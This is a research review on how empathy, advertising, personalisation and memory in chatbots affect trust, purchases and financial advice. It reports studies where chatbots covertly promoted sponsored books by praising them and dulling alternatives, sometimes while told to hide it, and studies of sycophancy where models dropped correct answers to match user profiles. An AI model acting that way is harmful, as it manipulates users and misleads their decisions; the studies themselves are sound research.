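In the same interviews, almost all participants said they shared more with a chatbot when it seemed empathetic, and some told it about grief or trauma. Most wanted empathy when the conversation was personal, but much less of it when they were looking something up or trying to finish a piece of work. One wanted a switch to turn the empathy on and off.

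These preferences are another reason why praise and emojis might have weakened an assistant discussing a flood budget, but they don't explain why adding personal references seemed to help. The interviews also can't show how common the suspicion is, because Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had found a chatbot empathetic, which excludes anyone who had always thought the sympathy was fake.

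### How assistants use conversations for advertising

In the flood experiment, nobody gained from changing the participants' minds. Advertising gives companies a financial reason to steer users, and by December 2026 several of the main assistants showed ads. The table draws on *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026), which compares assistants as of 6 December.

| Assistant | Where ads appear | What can shape them |
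|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below answers on the Free and Go plans | The current chat, location and language; also past chats, memory and reactions to ads if personalisation is on |
| Microsoft Copilot | In chats, for signed-in users without Microsoft 365 | The current chat; also chat history, memories and other Microsoft data if personalisation is on |
| Google's AI answers in Search | In Search, and inside the AI answer in 12 countries | The search; also the user's Google advertising profile if personalisation is on |
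| Meta AI | On Facebook and Instagram, not in the chat | Chats with Meta AI, except on topics that Meta lists as sensitive |
| Alexa | In shopping chats and Alexa+ conversations | Activity on Amazon |
| Gemini app, Claude, Perplexity | No ads | Not applicable |

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, and by 21 October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Personalised ads are on by default where the company offers them, as Zoltan notes. They were not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, and Cornelißen (2026) reports in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that OpenAI's EU privacy policy requires users' consent for them.

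According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads are labelled, run on separate systems from the chat model and do not influence its answers. Advertisers do not see people's chats, and ads do not appear near conversations about health or politics. Users can turn off personalisation, or remove ads altogether if they accept fewer free messages. Zoltan points out that nobody outside the company can verify that ads do not influence answers.

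If OpenAI keeps that promise, a user who asks about mattresses gets the same advice as before, with an ad underneath. The ad might make the user uneasy by revealing how much ChatGPT remembers, but it would be easy to recognise as an ad and ignore. In September 2026, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which bring the selling into a conversation. According to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, people who click on an ad can talk to an agent sponsored by the business. These users at least have a clear sign of who is paying.

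Meta keeps the selling outside the chat. Meta (2025) announced that conversations with its AI features would help personalise content and ads on its platforms from 16 December 2025. This does not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea, and users elsewhere cannot turn it off, according to Zoltan. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking might later see ads for boots on Instagram. That could feel intrusive, but it puts no pressure on them during the conversation.

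### When the recommendation is the advertisement

Before ads reached ChatGPT, people already worried that they would not recognise them. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) includes an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which more than a third of the written responses about ads in chatbot answers were about trust and objectivity. One respondent feared that people's trust in AI would stop them noticing "hidden advertisements".

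An experiment with real products suggests this fear is justified. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States each chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, expecting to receive it. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Others talked to a chatbot built on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The chatbot either listed sponsored books first with neutral descriptions or actively promoted them.

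Participants then said whether they had noticed any steering and which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of those books that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who reported no steering.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
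| Chatbot that promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to hide its promotion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from search to chat made little difference by itself, but the large increase came when the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade. None of these versions matches ChatGPT's current ads, which appear below the answer, but the second is closer to them than the third. A result like the 61.2% figure could occur if a company let advertisers influence the answers themselves.

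In the version with open promotion, the models personalised their descriptions of sponsored books more often than those of other books, by 65 percentage points. Readers were also more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where tailoring favoured sponsored books more heavily. However, Salvi and colleagues did not assign personalisation at random. Readers who said more about their tastes may have given the chatbot more material for tailoring and also been more open to its suggestions.

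Two other tactics were more strongly linked to sponsored choices, and both made the alternatives less attractive. The models added caveats to books without a sponsor, or described them in flat, unappealing terms. A shopper can recognise gushing praise as a sales pitch, but is unlikely to notice that a good book got a dull description.

When the researchers told the models to conceal their promotion, the gap in personalisation between sponsored and other books fell by about half, to 33 points. Fewer people noticed the steering, and fewer chose sponsored books. These results fit the idea that obvious tailoring can reveal a sales pitch, but the models also changed several other tactics, so the study can't show how much the change in tailoring contributed.

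The warning and labels helped people identify promoted books but did not clearly change what they chose. The share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%. This drop was not statistically significant, though the margin of error allows for a reduction of up to about 12 points. The two groups also took part in separate rounds of the experiment, a few weeks apart. More than half of the people told about the promotion still chose a sponsored book, which seems inconsistent with strong reactance.

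Participants rated the chatbots as more satisfying than the search page, and those who had used a persuasive chatbot were about as willing as the others to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. Salvi and colleagues did not include trust or felt pressure among their main outcomes, but these results suggest that the experience did not bother participants at the time or make them feel pushed.

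Some participants changed their minds after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, with or without labels, and by 3.2 points where the chatbot had only listed sponsored books first. In the search group, it fell by an insignificant 1.2 points. Only 30% to 39% had initially kept their book, so a 5-point fall is equivalent to roughly one in seven of them.

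Salvi and colleagues interpret this as reactance, but it could also be a sensible response to new information. A reader who wanted a novel because a chatbot praised it has less reason to want it after learning that the chatbot was instructed to do so, whether or not they resent the manipulation. To tell the two apart, the researchers could have asked people how angry they were, or offered them a different sponsored book that an independent reviewer had recommended. People reacting against the pressure would be more likely to turn down the second book and take the dollar than people who had only revised their opinion of the first.

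## Financial chatbots and whether users can judge tailored advice

Bad financial advice from a chatbot is harder to recognise than a bad book recommendation. A reader notices a dull novel within a few chapters, but someone who puts their savings into unsuitable funds may not find out for twenty years, and may then blame the market. Tailoring helps savers if it raises their trust mainly in good advice, but if it raises their trust in good and bad advice alike, it also makes them more likely to act on mistakes. Many people are exposed to this risk. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which around half of adults in the United States and Britain report using AI models for financial guidance.

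### Right and wrong replies from a bank's chatbot

*Trust Repair Strategies in Conversational Search* (Omodara, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, reports an experiment in which 104 people rated scripted replies from a banking chatbot. Personalised replies used the customer's name and recent transactions, empathetic replies acknowledged the customer's worries about money, and neutral replies just gave the information. Each style had a correct and an incorrect version. Every participant saw all six types in random order and rated their trust on a five-point scale.

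| Style | Trust when correct | Trust when incorrect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | about 3.06 | 1.96 | 1.10 |
| Personalised | about 3.29 | 2.90 | 0.39 |
| Empathetic | 3.35 | 3.12 | 0.23 |

Personalisation raised trust in correct replies by 0.23 points, and empathy raised it by 0.29. The two approximate figures in the table are calculated from these increases, assuming that Omodara compared each style with the neutral correct replies. If so, people trusted a wrong but empathetic reply about as much as a correct but neutral one.

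Omodara describes empathy and personalisation as a buffer that preserves trust when a chatbot makes mistakes. A bank might welcome that, since its customers won't leave after one mistake, but the same trust can lead customers to act on wrong answers. For example, a customer who still trusts the chatbot after it misstates their balance may go overdrawn.

Participants seem to have believed the wrong replies, at least partly. They rated the wrong personalised replies 2.89 for accuracy and the wrong empathetic ones 3.08, almost the same as their trust ratings. "Buffer" may therefore also be the wrong word, because it suggests that people noticed the mistakes and forgave them.

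The experiment has serious weaknesses. Participants read questions from hypothetical customers, so they had no money at stake and no account of their own to check. A real customer would notice a reply that mentioned a shop they had never visited. The errors may also have differed between styles. In the thesis's examples, the incorrect personalised and neutral replies give the wrong account balance, while the incorrect empathetic reply contains a faulty market analysis, which is probably harder to spot.

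The figure of 0.23 comes from 1,030 comparisons made by about 100 people, roughly ten each. Someone who likes personal replies will probably favour them in most of their comparisons, so treating all 1,030 as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

Omodara also reports an effect size of 0.00 for personalisation and concludes that its practical importance may be limited. But the very small p-value in the same paragraph implies an effect size between about 0.2 and 0.3, depending on the version of the formula. For the comparison between wrong empathetic and wrong personalised replies, the thesis gives an effect size of 74.02, although measures of this kind cannot exceed 1. The averages are therefore a better guide than the effect sizes.

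The thesis's conclusions go further than its data in places. Omodara calculated perceived benevolence by averaging how personalised and how empathetic people found each reply, so empathy would be expected to raise it. The chapter's summary says that replies with both empathy and personalisation earned the most trust, but none of the six types of reply combined them. It also says that trust "plummeted" when such replies were wrong, but the neutral replies lost the most trust.

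Even so, wrong replies in a personal or sympathetic style scored about a point higher than wrong neutral ones. The gap is too large to dismiss as a statistical artefact, though differences between the errors could explain some of it.

### An interview, four companies and an expert's ranking

A better test would let people talk to the chatbot and then compare their decisions with an independent standard. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, ran such a test at a university with 64 participants interested in investing, and analysed results from 60 of them.

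Each participant played an investor. With help from a financial expert, the researchers wrote three investor descriptions of 150 to 200 words each. One investor wanted growing healthcare companies and took measured risks. Another wanted steady dividends from established firms, and the third looked for undervalued companies in sectors that rise and fall with the economy. Each description implied three specific preferences, such as a liking for regular dividends, but did not list them.

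The AI adviser first interviewed the participant, asking questions until it judged that it had covered all the preferences. This took a median of just over five minutes. A model then turned the answers into a short profile. Takayanagi and colleagues scored the interviews for each type of investor with this formula:

elicitation accuracy = (1/n) × Σ (preferences captured in interview j ÷ preferences in the description)

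Here n is the number of interviews, and the sum runs over all of them. If one interview captured all three preferences and another captured only one, the accuracy would be (3/3 + 1/3) / 2, or about 0.67.

The AI advisers averaged 0.70, compared with 0.85 for a human expert who held nine interviews. They matched the expert on the healthcare investor (0.78 each) and came close on the dividend investor (0.82 against 0.89). They scored only 0.53 on the risk-taking investor, hardly better than the 0.50 expected from guessing. Some of these failures arose because participants confused growth stocks with value stocks or contradicted themselves. In other cases the model made up a preference.

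Next, the participant discussed four companies with the adviser, each in a separate conversation. The adviser had the company's share prices, a summary of its business and its latest earnings call. The tailored version also had the profile from the interview. The participant then ranked the companies by how much they wanted to invest in each.

To produce the correct ranking, the expert gave each company a point for every preference it satisfied. The researchers compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when they match exactly, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For four companies with no ties, the formula is

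ρ = 1 − Σd² / 10,

where d is the difference between a company's positions in the two rankings. If a participant swaps the top two companies, each is one place out, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8.

| Adviser | Average agreement with the expert's ranking |
|---|---|
| Not tailored | 0.110 |
| Tailored, all sessions | 0.310 |
| Tailored, profile mostly right | 0.481 |
| Tailored, profile mostly wrong | −0.228 |

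A profile counted as mostly right if it captured at least two of the three preferences. People with such a profile ranked the companies significantly better than people with the untailored adviser. Those with a mostly wrong profile tended to prefer the companies that suited their investor least. Whether tailoring helps on balance therefore depends on how often the profile is right.

The evidence that a good profile helps is stronger than the evidence that a bad profile is worse than no profile. Only about eight people had a mostly wrong profile, and the researchers don't report a significant difference between that group's rankings and those from the untailored sessions.

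The profile may not have caused all of the damage, either. Someone who misread their investor's description would probably give a misleading interview and then rank the companies badly, whatever the adviser told them. The untailored sessions also began with an interview, though the adviser never used it, so Takayanagi and colleagues could have divided those sessions into good and bad interviews too. If the rankings had differed as much there, the participants' misunderstandings would have been the more likely cause.

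### What participants noticed

Participants' ratings hardly reflected the difference in their decisions. On a seven-point scale, they gave the untailored adviser 5.76 and the tailored one 5.72 for understanding their needs. Both advisers scored 5.69 for knowledge of the stocks. Emotional trust was 5.10 without tailoring and 5.24 with it, which was not a significant difference. Only one of the seven ratings differed significantly. Participants thought the tailored adviser was better at providing the financial knowledge they needed.

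This comparison included 29 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest rise in trust. It probably didn't miss a rise in how well people felt understood, because people rated the tailored adviser slightly lower on this.

Ratings from the eight people with a wrong profile are more revealing, since they had the most reason to be unhappy. Takayanagi and colleagues don't report these ratings separately, but their other averages imply about 5.25 for how well the adviser understood their needs and 5.0 for emotional trust, compared with 5.90 and 5.33 from people whose profile was mostly right. Those with a wrong profile may have sensed a problem, but they still rated the adviser well above the midpoint of the scale. The group is too small to support further conclusions.

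The researchers conclude that inexperienced investors have "no safety net if the LLM makes a mistake". Role-play may have exaggerated this risk. People investing their own savings know what they want better than participants who have just read a description of someone's wishes, and they have more reason to object when an adviser gets those wishes wrong. But real investors would not have a financial expert's ranking to show them their mistake.

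### The cheerful adviser

The other 31 participants compared two tailored advisers, one extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other conscientious but more reserved and anxious. Average agreement with the expert's ranking was lower with the extroverted adviser (0.122) than with the conscientious one (0.260), but participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser in future (5.46 against 4.89 out of 7).

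The advisers' language may explain this, because clients who hear mostly good news may enjoy the conversation more but learn less from it. The extroverted adviser used more positive words and tended to pass over a company's serious drawbacks. The conscientious adviser used more negative and uncertain language and gave a more balanced account.

The safest reading of the study by Takayanagi and colleagues is that people preferred the cheerful adviser although its advice was no better and possibly worse. The researchers write that people trusted the worse adviser more, but the difference in emotional trust was significant only among participants whose interviews had gone well with both advisers, about 17 people. They also don't report a test of whether the two advisers' ranking scores differed by more than chance. The preference for the cheerful adviser fits the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues,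 in which a warmer style made a chatbot more appealing but not more helpful.

### Do newer models solve the problem?

The sessions took place between 24 October and 7 November 2024 and used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model even then. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes in the interview and contradict the user's statements less often, so fewer people would get advice based on a wrong profile. But people might still not recognise the bad advice that remained.

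General-purpose chatbots give fairly sound financial advice on average. Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write the questions they would ask an AI adviser, then simulated what would happen if people followed GPT-5.2's answers throughout their lives. Most would hold more diversified share funds and build up larger savings than they do now, as standard economic theory recommends. Tests with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results. Trusting such advice is therefore reasonable in many cases, particularly for someone who would otherwise have no adviser.

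The weaknesses were in how GPT-5.2 tailored its advice. It often relied on round numbers and fixed rules instead of adjusting to people's changing circumstances. It also recommended more shares to men than to women. About two-thirds of that gap came from differences in what men and women wrote, but the rest appeared when the researchers changed only the stated gender. A woman reading her own plan cannot tell whether the model would have given a man different advice.

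A reply can also look more tailored than it is. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four OpenAI models 1,000 fictional client profiles and asked for portfolios. They fitted simpler statistical models to see which client facts best predicted the recommendations. For most of the OpenAI models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income had little influence. Recommendations from GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, depended on the facts more evenly.

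A good adviser should also give risk tolerance heavy weight, so the figures don't prove that any portfolio was wrong. But they show why users would struggle to judge the tailoring. A chatbot may mention a client's age, income and two children, then recommend almost the same portfolio it would give anyone else with the same attitude to risk. The client would have to compare many people's answers to notice this.

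Relying on one answer is risky because people don't answer consistently. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used an American survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how willing they were to take financial risks. The answer changed in 41% of households. The researchers gave 800 of the household profiles to seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, changing only the answer to that question. When the answer changed, the recommended share of savings in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

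Bakshi and colleagues also worked out how much attention an answer of this kind deserves. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.47, and the other facts in their profiles, such as age and wealth, predicted 21% of the variation in answers. The weight on the new information in the answer should then be

λ = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33.

If a client's circumstances suggest a risk tolerance of 2 on a four-point scale but the client answers 3, the best estimate of their true attitude is about 2.33. This assumes that changes in people's answers are mostly noise. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys and must have changed some people's minds. However, the advice swung by similar amounts in another sample, which was tested twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between.

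Giving the answer less weight also has a drawback. When the researchers told the models that the answer was unreliable, some gave steadier advice, but the average stock allocation for clients who had said they would take no risk at all rose from 4% to 22%. Many of those clients would presumably feel ignored by the adviser.

None of these three papers tested how people react to the advice. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 American adults financial advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner or an online forum. The recommendation, figures and main reasoning stayed the same, but people judged the message and its safety differently depending on the style. They liked the planner's style best, even without a label saying who had written it.

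Participants who thought the advice was better also trusted it more, but some of that perceived quality came from the writing, since the substance was the same. Style, label and type of decision together explained only about 10% to 15% of the variation in people's ratings of quality, trust and willingness to follow the advice. The advice was not tailored to the participants, and none of it was deliberately bad, so the experiment doesn't repeat the test by Takayanagi and colleagues with a newer model.

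### Understanding or agreement?

If people can't judge the advice, they may judge it by how it makes them feel, and agreement can feel like being understood. An investor who is excited about one company may feel that an adviser who shares the excitement understands them. An adviser who understood them better might point out that they will need the money for a house next year.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user rather than be accurate, is a particular danger for tailored advice because a user's profile contains opinions the model can agree with. *PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for chatbot memory, distinguishes between repeating a belief the user once expressed, flattering the user's view of themselves, and deferring to expertise the user has claimed. A financial chatbot that has stored a user's claim to be an experienced trader could do all three.

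In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini for their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Each request ended with a question like "Was I wrong?"

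The models answered with no background information, with a student's full conversation, or with a short memory profile drawn from it. Another model classified an answer as sycophantic if it contained no hint that the user had done anything wrong. The table shows how often answers were sycophantic without background information, and the estimated change in percentage points when the model had some.

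| Model | No background | With the conversation | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile increased agreement far more than the conversation it came from. However, only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction may have mattered more than the information. The first-day results in the DeepMind trial have the same problem.

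Unrelated conversations with no information about the student also increased agreement, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The models did not become more agreeable with students whose personalities they had inferred more accurately. The extra agreement therefore had little to do with understanding the student.

The results were different for politics. The students rated how closely a model's explanations of policy issues, written with and without access to their conversations, matched their own views. Access to the conversations brought the explanations closer to a student's views only if the model had correctly inferred those views. Because the model had to understand students' views to mirror them, a user who valued being understood might welcome the same reply that a critic would call sycophantic.

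The study was small, all its participants were students, and the researchers built their own simple memory system because they could not test the commercial ones. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant increase, so profiles don't always make a model more agreeable. "There are many ways to personalize models without making them overly agreeable," Jain says in Zewe's MIT News article, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*.

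### When a profile changes a factual answer

Many financial questions have a single correct answer, which most personal advice doesn't. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions about company accounts. In some tests, the user insisted on a wrong answer. In others, the model received invented details of the user's beliefs, preferences and past behaviour that pointed away from the correct answer. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models on a test called FinanceBench.

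| Model | Question alone | User insists on a wrong answer | Profile points to a wrong answer | Profile, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 87% | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 69% | 55% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 24% | 61% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 79% | 66% | 32% | 65% |

GPT-5.2 generally kept its answers when the user contradicted it directly, but got about half of the questions wrong when the same pressure came from a profile. Neutral background text had little effect on accuracy, so the profile's extra length did not explain the errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, because direct contradiction reduced its accuracy at least as much as the profile did. On a harder test that required the models to search company filings, Claude Opus 4.5 did as well with the profile as without it.

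For the filtered results, a second model removed biased preferences before the main model answered, which recovered part of the lost accuracy. Without the filter, the models acknowledged the profile's influence in only 23% to 49% of their FinanceBench answers. Following a preference can be legitimate. An analyst who always calculates profit in a particular way may want the chatbot to do the same, provided it explains that it has. Otherwise, a user can't tell a calculation done their way from a mistake.

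These are worst cases, because Zhao and colleagues wrote each profile to conflict with the correct answer. Most of what a real chatbot remembers is unrelated to a company's accounts. The results show that a conflicting profile can affect a chatbot's answers, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

### How a memory can lose the correction

Storing information about a user as short notes can cause problems. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) wrote artificial conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality. They asked five models a related question, giving them either the whole conversation or notes made from it by one of three commercial memory systems. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly without the conversation or notes switched to the user's wrong answer.

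Given the whole conversation, GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7% of the moral questions. Given the notes instead, it switched on 18.1%, 34.3% or 41.2%, depending on the memory system. The increase was much smaller on the science and medical questions, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. Financial questions with a definite answer may be more like the science and medical ones, while questions about how much risk to take leave more room for the user's opinion. The researchers did not test either kind of financial question.

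The notes were the main problem. Suppose a user writes that gold never loses value, and the chatbot explains that it often has. A system that extracts facts about the user may store "believes gold never loses value" and discard the explanation. In the experiment, the memory system Mem0 produced wrong answers to 42.1% of the moral questions when the assistant had challenged the user, almost as many as when it had supported them (43.7%). The figure fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake during the conversation.

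The same influence can also help the user. When users had expressed correct beliefs, models given notes from two of the systems correctly answered 87% of the moral questions they had previously got wrong. Memory seems to move a model's answers towards the user's opinion whether or not that opinion is true.

When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with a short summary of what both sides had said, wrong switches on the moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and the model remembered facts from long conversations slightly better. The conversations were artificial, so it's unclear how often this problem affects real users, and the summaries couldn't handle beliefs that change over time. But the improvement suggests a chatbot can remember a user's opinions without adopting them.

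None of these three studies of sycophancy measured whether agreement made people trust the model more. Jain and colleagues cite research by Sun and Wang in which agreeing with users raised trust when the model was otherwise less friendly. That finding and participants' preference for the cheerful adviser make it plausible that people reward agreement, but none of these studies had investors choose between an adviser who understood them and one who agreed with them.

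### Checking the profile instead of the advice

Users may be better at judging whether an adviser has understood them than whether its advice is good. Most people can say whether they plan to buy a house next year, but few know if 60% in stocks is right for them. If a chatbot showed users its profile of them before giving advice, they could correct it. The profile would need plain language, since participants in the study by Takayanagi and colleagues did not always know the difference between a growth stock and a value stock.

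Bakshi and colleagues tried a simple version of this idea by having the adviser ask one clarifying question about the client's attitude to risk. When the client corrected an earlier answer, the average swing in the recommended share of stocks fell from 33.5 percentage points to 1.9. When the client confirmed that their attitude had changed, the advice still changed with it. But the researchers scripted the clients' replies, and a real person who is unsure how much risk they can bear may be just as unsure when asked again.

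## What tailoring can do when the assistant knows little

Suppose someone opens a new account and asks where to put their savings. The best answer depends on when they will need the money, whether they have debts, and how they would feel if their savings lost a fifth of their value. The assistant has none of this information. Researchers call this a cold start. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* that it also affects existing users, whenever a request depends on preferences that earlier conversations didn't cover. For example, an assistant with two years of someone's recipe requests still has little information that would help it answer their question about savings.

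### Four ways to answer a stranger

The assistant could give the generic advice to keep a few months' spending in an easy-access account, pay off expensive debts, and put the rest in a cheap index fund. This is sound for many people, but bad for someone who needs the whole sum for a house deposit next spring. Even when the advice is right, users may find it unhelpful. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite research in which users named one-size-fits-all replies and the lack of memory between sessions as the main faults of mental health chatbots.

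The assistant could guess what a user needs from group traits such as age. If the user is 28, it might recommend shares, because most people of that age can leave their savings alone for decades. The user gets a more specific answer without extra effort, but the answer is wrong for a 28-year-old who is about to buy a house. Such guesses can also produce the stereotyped replies that many people in the survey by Wang and colleagues worried about.

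It could ask when the user will need the money. This takes time, and the user may lose patience or not know the answer.

Alternatively, the assistant could learn about the user gradually. This takes the least effort, but it doesn't improve the first answer, which the user may rely on to decide where to put their savings. It also may not make the assistant seem more capable. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, memory made replies feel more personal but didn't raise ratings of competence.

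### When is a profile good enough to use?

The investment study by Takayanagi and colleagues provides figures for a rough calculation of how often a profile must be right for tailoring to pay off. Agreement with the expert's ranking averaged 0.481 when the adviser's profile was mostly right, −0.228 when it was mostly wrong, and 0.110 without tailoring. If p is the share of profiles that are mostly right, tailoring improves the average when

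0.481p − 0.228(1 − p) > 0.110

0.709p > 0.338

p > 0.48 (approximately).

Tailoring did better overall in the study because about three-quarters of the profiles were mostly right. An assistant that used a new user's age to guess what they wanted might not get 48% of its profiles mostly right.

This figure illustrates the reasoning and is not a general threshold. The −0.228 comes from only about eight people. The threshold would fall to 0.23 if the true value were 0 and rise to 0.62 if it were −0.5.

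The calculation also assumes that people with a wrong profile would otherwise have done as well as everyone else. That may not be true of those who had misread their investor's description. If people with a wrong profile would have scored −0.228 even without tailoring, the wrong profiles did no harm, and tailoring would be worthwhile at any success rate above zero.

Finally, the formula gives gains and losses equal weight. Someone who could lose a house deposit might reasonably want much better odds than 48%.

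### Choosing what to ask

Asking questions can make a profile more accurate, but most people will answer only a few, so the assistant has to choose them well. One approach is to pick the question that should reduce uncertainty about the user the most:

information gain = uncertainty before the answer − expected uncertainty after it.

Suppose half of new savers need their money within two years, half don't, and nothing else matters for the advice. The assistant then starts with one bit of uncertainty, the same as for a coin toss. Asking "When will you need the money?" removes all of it if people answer correctly. Asking "Do you like charts?" might also divide users evenly, but if people who like charts are equally common in both groups, the answer gives no information about where the savings should go.

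CAPE, a system built by Bose and colleagues, uses this principle. It first learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. When a new user answers a question, it uses Bayes' rule to update its estimates of all their other preferences, including ones it never asks about. In one example, two simulated users wanted to know why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE asked both whether they liked a conversational tone. One said yes, so it next asked that user about humour. The other said no, so it asked about formal definitions instead.

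The researchers tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, common-sense and social problems, using simulated users whose preferences concerned only how to explain an answer. The table shows how well replies suited the user, on a scale where 0% is the result with no information about the user's preferences and 100% is the result with full information.

| Basis for the reply | Share of the possible improvement |
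|---|---|
| Five questions from a small model with no special training | 18–31% |
| Five questions from a model trained by trial and error | 55–76% |
| The average person's preferences, with no questions | 72–82% |
| Five questions chosen by CAPE | 77–87% |

Knowing what people usually want helped far more than asking them questions. CAPE's five questions added only 4 to 6 percentage points over relying on average preferences without asking anything. The untrained model did badly partly because it had no data about other people's preferences.

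The way CAPE chose its questions also mattered less than the links it had learned between preferences. When it chose questions at random, it needed about one more question to get the same result. Without those links, its replies were barely better than the average, however many questions it asked.

Aiming for the average user may work less well for savings advice. Most readers can tolerate a medium level of detail, but a plan for someone who needs their money in fifteen years suits neither a person who needs it next spring nor one who needs it in thirty years. A question about timing could therefore be much more useful than the questions in this experiment.

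### When users don't know the answer

Information gain depends on people giving accurate answers. In the savings example, if one person in five answers the timing question wrongly, the gain falls from one bit to about 0.28. An assistant that treats every answer as correct will be too confident in its profile.

Some financial questions are too technical for users to answer meaningfully. Takayanagi and colleagues give the example of asking a beginner whether they prefer bonds or ETFs, which are funds that trade like shares. In their study, some participants gave contradictory answers. An investor might ask for shares that don't rise and fall with the economy, but also express interest in consumer discretionary companies, which sell non-essential goods and so depend heavily on the economy.

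More questions of the same kind would not help this investor. The adviser would need to notice the contradiction, explain it, and ask something easier, such as whether the investor would sell if their savings fell by a fifth. CAPE has no way to do this. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't help people form preferences they haven't yet considered.

### Too few questions, or the wrong ones

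Models have often asked too few questions. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on ten sets of problems, again with simulated users. The models could ask up to five questions but averaged fewer than 1.5. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and problem set (29%), the replies after asking suited the user less well than generic ones. The best combination achieved only 40% of the improvement possible with full knowledge of the user's preferences.

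Models that asked more questions generally did better, but asking more did not always help. When the researchers made the models ask a fixed number of questions, the replies suited users better on social problems and worse on maths and science.

Tailoring also made the models less accurate. They solved 65.2% of the problems when they answered normally, 61.8% when they received the user's preferences in advance, and 60.1% when they had to ask. About two-thirds of the loss therefore came from adapting the answer, and the rest from the extra conversation. A simple explanation of compound interest doesn't help a saver if the model gets the sum wrong. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at tailoring answers while keeping them accurate.

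Other models ask plenty of questions but learn little from them. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), three freely available models asked an average of two, four and six questions when a plan didn't match a person's goals. Most of the questions were about how the plan related to the goals. With one model, Qwen, fewer than 20% were about the goals alone.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) compared models on long office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked for clarification in 52% of its sessions, far more often than Claude, but succeeded in 3% of sessions, compared with Claude's 11%. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that the questions did harm, but it does show that asking often doesn't guarantee success.

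*LHAW* (2026), another set of tests for long tasks, counts three kinds of excessive questioning: repeating a question, asking for something the user has already said, and asking several questions for little benefit. Someone who has said the money is for a house deposit in May will not like being asked when they need it. Training can reduce these problems. *When and What to Ask* (2026) rewarded models for meeting detailed criteria, and both their questions and their final answers improved.

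### Learning from ratings

An assistant can also learn what people like from how they rate its replies. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with putting information about the user in the prompt. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries described how they wanted AI to behave and rated replies from various models. Two years later, 530 of them talked to four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 without knowing which was which.

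One version was the ordinary model. In another, the researchers added information about the participant to the prompt. For some participants, this information included only demographic facts such as age, gender and employment, while for others it also included a summary of their stated preferences and past ratings.

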